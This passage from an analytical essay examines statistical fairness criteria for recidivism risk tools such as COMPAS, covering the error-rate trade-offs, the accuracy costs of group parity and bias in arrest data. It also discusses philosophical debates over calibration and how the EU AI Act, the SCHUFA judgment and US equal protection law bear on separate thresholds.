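No crossing can equalise all three statistics. In Chouldechova's formula linking the error rates to the base rate p, the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for Blues and 0.67 for Greens, a ratio of 2.25. At least one other term in the formula must therefore differ between the groups. At A, the Blue false positive rate is 2.25 times the Green one. At B, the tool correctly flags 2.25 times as large a share of Green reoffenders as of Blue ones. At C, Greens have 2.25 times as many false positives for each true positive. For example, if the false positive and false negative rates were all 25% in both groups, the positive predictive value would be 82% for Blues and 67% for Greens.

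Point C exists only if the two DET curves meet between their endpoints, which they do in SAPMOC II because they are mirror images. If the scores ranked members of one group more accurately throughout, that group's curve could lie entirely below the other's, and no pair of thresholds would equalize both error rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Moritz Hardt and others, that equalizes them by making some decisions at random.

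Lagioia and colleagues say that separate thresholds avoid the complete uniformity that Property 2 would require under a single threshold. They reason that with two thresholds the population's confusion matrix is the sum of the groups' matrices. But this is also true with one threshold, and a separate threshold only adds a second number to adjust. Their proof of Property 2 uses only the counts in the matrices, not the thresholds, so if the property were true, it would rule out A, B and C as well.

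### What parity costs in accuracy

Lagioia and colleagues acknowledge that separate thresholds treat people with the same score differently. With thresholds of 0.77 for Blues and 0.5 for Greens, a Blue with a score of 0.6 gets probation and a Green with the same score does not, even if their records are identical. They add that if the scores are calibrated, different thresholds will reduce accuracy for at least one group. This holds when the comparison is with the best common threshold, but if the common threshold is 0.77, moving the Greens back to 0.5 lowers total errors from about 890 to 800.

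Corbett-Davies and colleagues had proved a more general result in 2017. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, given everything known about them, and let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented. The net benefit of detaining the defendant is p − c, so the best rule detains everyone for whom p is greater than c. The threshold is the same for everybody because c is the same for everybody.

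If detention rates must be equal, the best rule changes to detaining the riskiest 30%, say, of each group, and that cutoff usually falls at a different level of risk in each. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to separate thresholds, though at different values. The loss comes from people whose risk falls between the two thresholds. If officials detain a Green with a 55% risk and release a Blue with a 75% risk, swapping the two would prevent 0.2 more crimes on average without increasing the number of people detained.

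To estimate the size of the loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. They trained their own model, without race as an input, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
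|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold has a drawback too, since it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% and 14%. Such gaps can arise even when base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. A common threshold gave that population a higher detention rate and more false positives.

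The theorem assumes that p is the true risk. When scores are not calibrated, separate thresholds can make a tool more accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give an example from COMPAS in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a common cut-off detains some women who are less risky than men it releases. A cut-off two points higher for women would hold both to roughly the same level of risk.

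In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) use Lagioia and colleagues' work to support the objection that any attempt to equalize groups gives members of some groups an advantage over others with the same score, which they call "latent affirmative action". They describe Lagioia and colleagues' work as an analysis of how COMPAS performs, although its results on thresholds come from the invented models. Their paper, which offers no data, proposes minimizing a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a tolerance, such as five percentage points, instead of making them equal.

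A tolerance would reduce the loss of accuracy but would not usually remove the need for separate thresholds. In SAPMOC II, the false negative rates are 22 points apart at a common threshold of 0.5 and still 17 points apart at 0.77. Wu and colleagues concede that someone must decide which group benefits from the permitted gap, and that deliberately choosing by race would be legally controversial.

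### Arrests as a measure of reoffending

The Broward County estimates count arrests, not crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this overstates how much fairness reduces public safety. They write that police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, so a tool that predicts arrests accurately will exaggerate the risk that black defendants pose. They cite figures in which black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. If a fairness requirement corrects for no more bias than the arrest data contain, it does not reduce safety.

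They cite Lagioia and colleagues for the objection that error rates must be read in light of each group's base rate. They reply that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. The SAPMOC models cannot be used to answer this, because their base rates are true by stipulation. Lagioia and colleagues do accept that uneven detection of crime can bias a tool's training data.

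The article's statistical evidence is weaker than its argument. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analysed 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data, about a third from each of three scales, and found that black people had scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say this comparison controls for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no measure of prior offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had noted that black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have prior arrests, which could explain part of the gap.

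Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained models on these data with and without fairness requirements. Under statistical parity, accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. "Accuracy" means agreement with COMPAS's high or low rating, since the file of scores does not record who reoffended. They checked the predictions against real outcomes using records of arrests within two years. In their tables, they count a low-risk prediction as "positive". The table below reverses this, so a false positive is again someone wrongly predicted to reoffend.

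| Requirement and group | Predicted reoffenders | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, 621 black people | 218 → 14 | 63 → 2 | 107 → 250 |
| Statistical parity, 623 others | 82 → 9 | 27 → 1 | 124 → 171 |
| Equalized odds, 621 black people | 296 → 156 | 96 → 27 | 62 → 133 |
| Equalized odds, 623 others | 135 → 63 | 45 → 12 | 89 → 128 |

The model that satisfies statistical parity does so by predicting that almost nobody will reoffend. It flags 23 of 1,244 people, and its overall accuracy is about 66%, compared with 74% for the unconstrained model and 65% for labelling everyone low-risk.

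The equalized odds result is more favourable to their case, with only eight more errors in total than the unconstrained model. But the error rates, measured by arrests, remain unequal. The false positive rate is 8% for black people and 3% for others, and the false negative rates are 51% and 72%. The model flags about half as many people in both groups, so it has a similar effect to a higher common threshold, as in the 0.77 example.

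How much the missed arrests matter depends on how many reflect behaviour that a court wants to prevent. On net, the statistical parity model moved 204 black people from high to low risk, and 143 of them were later arrested. These changes reduced errors only if at least 42 of the 143 had not committed the kind of crime the tool is meant to predict. That is possible, especially if the aim is to predict violence and many of the arrests were for minor offences, but the article has no data on what these people did.

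This objection applies less to the estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues because they count only arrests for violent crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel say researchers believe unequal policing affects these arrests less. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this too, citing figures in which black people are arrested for violent crimes at a much higher rate than white people but convicted at a lower rate. They also argue that developers can often find another model that is just as accurate and has smaller disparities. The 2017 theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the best rule for someone who knows each defendant's true risk, which real models only estimate.

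## What the authors ask of law and policy

Lagioia and colleagues treat a failed parity test as a reason for further inquiry, not as proof that a tool is unfair. They write that group parities are at most "proxies for fairness" or "clues to possible instances of injustice". Unequal error rates may come from scores that overstate the risk of one group, or from a threshold that is too low for everybody, which produces many false positives, most of them in the group with more people above the threshold. The base rates may also really differ, in which case the scores and the threshold may both be sound.

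An unfair system can also pass a parity test. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) imagine a jury that convicts black defendants more readily than white ones on the same evidence, and prosecutors who charge black people even when the evidence is weak but white people only when it is strong. Many of the black defendants are therefore clearly innocent, and the jury acquits enough of them that the rate of false convictions is the same for both groups, despite both biases.

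Lagioia and colleagues see whether to enforce a parity as a political choice that belongs to "competent human decision-makers, under appropriate scrutiny". They offer principles for designing tools and making policy, but they don't draft a legal rule or specify who should decide, what scrutiny is appropriate, or how large a gap should prompt an inquiry.

### Screening, aid and scarce places

Their first example is a tool that predicts diabetes so that doctors can offer tests and dietary advice to people at high risk. The disease is more common in one group because that group has higher rates of obesity or of a genetic risk factor. Suppose the tool flags 300 of 1,000 people in that group and 100 of 1,000 in the other. Statistical parity, with 200 people flagged in each group, would take the tests away from 100 people at high risk and give them to 100 people at lower risk. A tool that identifies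 families in hardship raises the same problem, since parity would move aid from the poorer group to the richer one. In both cases, people with the same risk would get different treatment, errors would increase, and the gap in health or wealth might widen.

Lagioia and colleagues go too far in extending this objection to every parity except equal predictive values. A health service might reasonably want to find the same share of each group's diabetics, especially if its tool misses more cases in one group because the developers had little data on that group. Lowering that group's threshold would require extra tests without taking any away from the other group.

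They see a better case for separate thresholds when an institution has a limited number of jobs or course places to offer. A university that wants a more diverse student body could accept lower scores from an underrepresented group. If the scores are calibrated, some applicants will lose their places to others who are less likely to finish the course. If the scores are not calibrated, a lower threshold may even improve accuracy. For example, a tool might underrate the disadvantaged group because it gives credit for attending an expensive school that only the other group can afford, or because its training data predate an improvement in the disadvantaged group's results.

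In law enforcement, by contrast, they find separate thresholds hard to justify and expect calibration to be the main standard of fairness between groups. They give little argument for treating law enforcement differently. The most likely reason is that a lower threshold for one group would deprive some of its members of their liberty because of the group they belong to.

### Other ways to reduce the harm

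Lagioia and colleagues suggest two changes for reoffending tools that treat both groups alike. One is to raise the threshold for everyone, because longer detention can harden the attitudes of people who would not have reoffended, make it more difficult for them to return to society, and hurt their families. A higher threshold spares more people in the group with more positive predictions, though not necessarily a larger share of them. Raising SAPMOC II's threshold to 0.77, for example, clears less than half of the flagged Blues but more than half of the flagged Greens. The authors accept that this reduces accuracy.

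The other change alters what happens to people with a high-risk label, without changing the scores or labels. Officials could release them with support and supervision instead of detaining them for longer. Lagioia and colleagues cite Bernard Harcourt's argument that punishing predicted risk falls mainly on people who are already poor, unemployed or badly educated, and does little to reduce crime. They add that this objection may not apply when a prediction leads to help.

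This second change would also affect the threshold and the fairness dispute. When a false alarm leads to a few unnecessary appointments instead of months in jail, the harm F in the formula F / (F + M) is smaller, so the right threshold is lower and the tool should flag more people. The Greens may then be the ones to complain, because SAPMOC I misses a larger share of Green reoffenders than of Blue ones. This favours the Greens if a flag means losing probation but disadvantages them if it means getting help.

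### Adjustable final stages

The authors' most technical proposal would let officials adjust more than a threshold. Many prediction systems, including deep neural networks, compute in stages, each using the results of the one before. The early stages handle many quantities, which the last few reduce to a handful of "pre-scores" and then to a single score. Lagioia and colleagues propose exposing the last two or three stages, with charts of how reoffenders and non-reoffenders are distributed across the pre-scores. Officials could then choose which regions of the chart lead to a positive prediction and see the confusion matrix that each choice produces.

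Suppose one pre-score mainly tracks violence, another mainly tracks petty theft, and the final score is their sum. A threshold on that sum counts a high value on either as equally serious. An official who could see both pre-scores might refuse release only when the violence score is high, a policy that no threshold on the sum could produce.

This does not require anyone to explain how the early stages work, which the authors consider impossible for most systems with very many inputs. They leave design guidelines to others and acknowledge that feasibility depends on the system. Pre-scores in a real network may not correspond to anything as recognizable as violence or theft, and officials who cannot interpret them would be choosing regions by their statistical results alone. Freely drawn regions could also single out one group without mentioning it. The scrutiny Lagioia and colleagues ask for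 would have to cover the choice of regions as well as the model.

### Is calibration necessary for fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden offers the strongest support for the authors' preference for calibration. His *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) tests eleven common criteria against a tool that is plainly fair. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. The tool uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

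In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
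| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of positive predictions | 60% | 50% |

In this example, every criterion fails except calibration of scores. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though violating one may be evidence of unfairness. There is a good reason to want calibration, since without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups. But he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, which may also depend on how the tool works internally.

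His result only partly supports Lagioia and colleagues, because the predictive parity that they call "calibration" fails in the coin example too.

Di Bello and colleagues agree that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, but note that critics can discount Hedden's example because people are assigned to his rooms at random and the rooms have no social meaning. Being in room A does not change anyone's coin, whereas hiring discrimination can lower a minority's incomes and so raise its members' risk scores. Di Bello and colleagues propose that nobody should face a higher risk of a mistaken verdict because of a protected characteristic such as race, and that courts may sometimes have to consider that characteristic to prevent this. They limit the principle to trials and leave open whether it applies elsewhere.

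The political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen denies that calibration is necessary. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he describes 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men and only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee ignores gender and judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are. An approved man therefore has an 84% chance of being qualified and an approved woman has a 27% chance, although both error rates are 10% for each gender.

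He argues that most people would not call this committee biased against men. If unequal predictive values are acceptable in hiring, it is hard to see why they would be unfair in sentencing. He considers several possible differences between the two cases, such as the use of a computer, the harm of punishment and the role of the state, and finds that none explains why sentencing should be judged differently. He also adapts an argument by the philosopher Robert Long, who defends calibration. Long says that a black defendant has no complaint about unequal false positive rates if COMPAS would have given a white defendant with the same record the same score. By the same reasoning, an unqualified man has no complaint about the committee, because an unqualified woman has the same 10% chance of approval.

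A defender of calibration can reply that "qualified" is a verdict, not a probability. But to report calibrated probabilities, a committee would have to use gender and mark women down because of past discrimination. Hedden discusses a similar conflict, in which the coins have no labels but everyone in room A has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has a 30% chance. Only a tool that used the room could be calibrated, and he is inclined to keep calibration and let the tool use the room. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a decision-maker may use group membership when it is informative, which the Wisconsin court allowed for gender in *Loomis*.

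Lippert-Rasmussen is more confident that the same standard should apply to hiring and sentencing than he is about what that standard should be. He does not recommend that courts equalize error rates, because they must also consider crime and the legitimacy of the law. In the journal version, *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he allows that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates define fairness. Even if neither does, a judge who reads scores as probabilities has a practical reason to want them calibrated.

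### When the records are uneven

Lagioia and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is only as reliable as the outcomes used to check it. They note that if police watch one group more closely, they detect more of its reoffending, and a tool trained on police records will give members of that group higher scores than equally risky people in other groups.

Suppose that 40% of Blues and 40% of Greens with the same history reoffend, and that police catch 80% of the Blue reoffenders and 50% of the Green ones. The recorded rates are then 32% and 20%. A tool that gives these Blues a score of 0.32 and these Greens 0.20 is perfectly calibrated to the records. With a threshold of 0.25, it would deny probation to the Blues and grant it to the Greens, although their real risk is identical.

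A tool that ignored group membership would give everyone with this history the same score, 0.26 if the groups are the same size. This would treat equal risks equally, but the tool would fail a calibration test against arrests, because 32% of the Blues and 20% of the Greens are arrested. An auditor who insisted on calibration would push the developer towards a worse tool that gives the two groups different scores.

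Separate thresholds could correct the first tool. A Blue score of 0.32 and a Green score of 0.20 represent the same risk, so the Blue threshold should be 1.6 times as high. Calculating this correction would require each group's detection rate, which cannot be worked out from arrest records. Lagioia and colleagues accept separate thresholds as a remedy for biased data, but this is hard to reconcile with their view that such thresholds are hard to justify in law enforcement, where uneven detection is most likely. Their preference for calibration holds only if the records measure reoffending about equally well in each group.

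### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, does not require any group parity. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others as "high-risk". Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. This would include a typical reoffending score, so whether the ban covers the use of such a score depends largely on the word "solely".

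Under Recital 42, which explains the ban, people should not be judged on predicted behaviour without objective facts linking them to a crime and without human assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, also describes the ban as limited in scope. A tool is therefore probably lawful if it draws on past convictions and a judge weighs its score with the rest of the file. A version of SAPMOC I that learned its rule from data would be less clearly lawful, because it ends in an automatic refusal of probation.

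Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, provided the assessment is not based solely on profiling. A separate entry covers systems that help judges establish facts and apply the law. The list also includes admissions, recruitment and eligibility for public benefits, three of the authors' other examples. Providers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and, where appropriate, tell users how the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not specify whether performance means ProPublica's error rates or Northpointe's predictive values.

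These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in use by then must comply only once their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, the ban applies to reoffending tools but the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

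Human oversight, required by Article 14, is one of the postponed duties. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, resist trusting them too much, and disregard or reverse an output. This protects the third step of a decision. Lagioia and colleagues also want officials to control the second step by setting thresholds or prediction regions, which Article 14 does not require. Their proposal could create a legal risk for a public authority, because under Article 25 a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. To avoid this, the provider would need to plan for the permitted adjustments when it first assesses the system.

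Checking any parity also requires data on who belongs to which group. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organizations that use such systems and to other AI systems. It is unclear whether using ethnic origin to set separate thresholds would count as correcting bias.

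### The SCHUFA judgment

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2023, tests the authors' separation of scoring from deciding. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and it refused to disclose the weights. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

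The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the lender almost always refused applicants with low scores. Treating the score as only a step before the lender's decision would have left a gap in applicants' protection, because the lender did not know how the agency had calculated it.

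The judgment undermines any attempt to divide legal responsibility between those who score and those who decide. A company that only produces scores can have the duties of a decision-maker, and having a person sign off at the last step does not remove those duties if the score in practice determines the result. The judgment does not show that scoring and deciding are the same activity. A probability of repayment is still an estimate that can be accurate or inaccurate, and whether it counts as a decision depends on what the lender does with it.

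A separate directive from 2016, not the GDPR, covers the work of police and criminal justice authorities, and its Article 11 also restricts solely automated decisions. Applying *SCHUFA* to a reoffending score would therefore require extending the ruling's reasoning to a different law and showing how strongly judges rely on the score.

### Race-based thresholds in US law

In the United States, the main obstacle to separate thresholds is the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. When a state classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. A higher COMPAS cut-off for black defendants would be an explicit racial classification even if its purpose was to equalize error rates. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), in the *Florida State University Law Review*, argues more generally that discrimination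 law usually works as a side constraint rather than as a measure of fairness for developers to maximize.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found their goals too vague for courts to measure and objected that the programmes disadvantaged some applicants because of race, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. The Court noted that its precedents recognise a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified past discrimination that broke the law. A state that could prove such discrimination by a particular police force might defend a corrected threshold on this ground, but a general belief that policing is uneven would not be enough.

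The ruling also limits the authors' education example. Harvard had considered race as one factor among many, so a lower cut-off for applicants of one race would be even harder to defend. The Court had already rejected a fixed bonus for minority applicants at the University of Michigan in 2003. Since 1991, US federal law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lagioia and colleagues refer to disadvantaged and underrepresented groups but do not require that these be defined by race. A university could still set a lower threshold for applicants from poor families, because US courts do not apply strict scrutiny to classifications by income.
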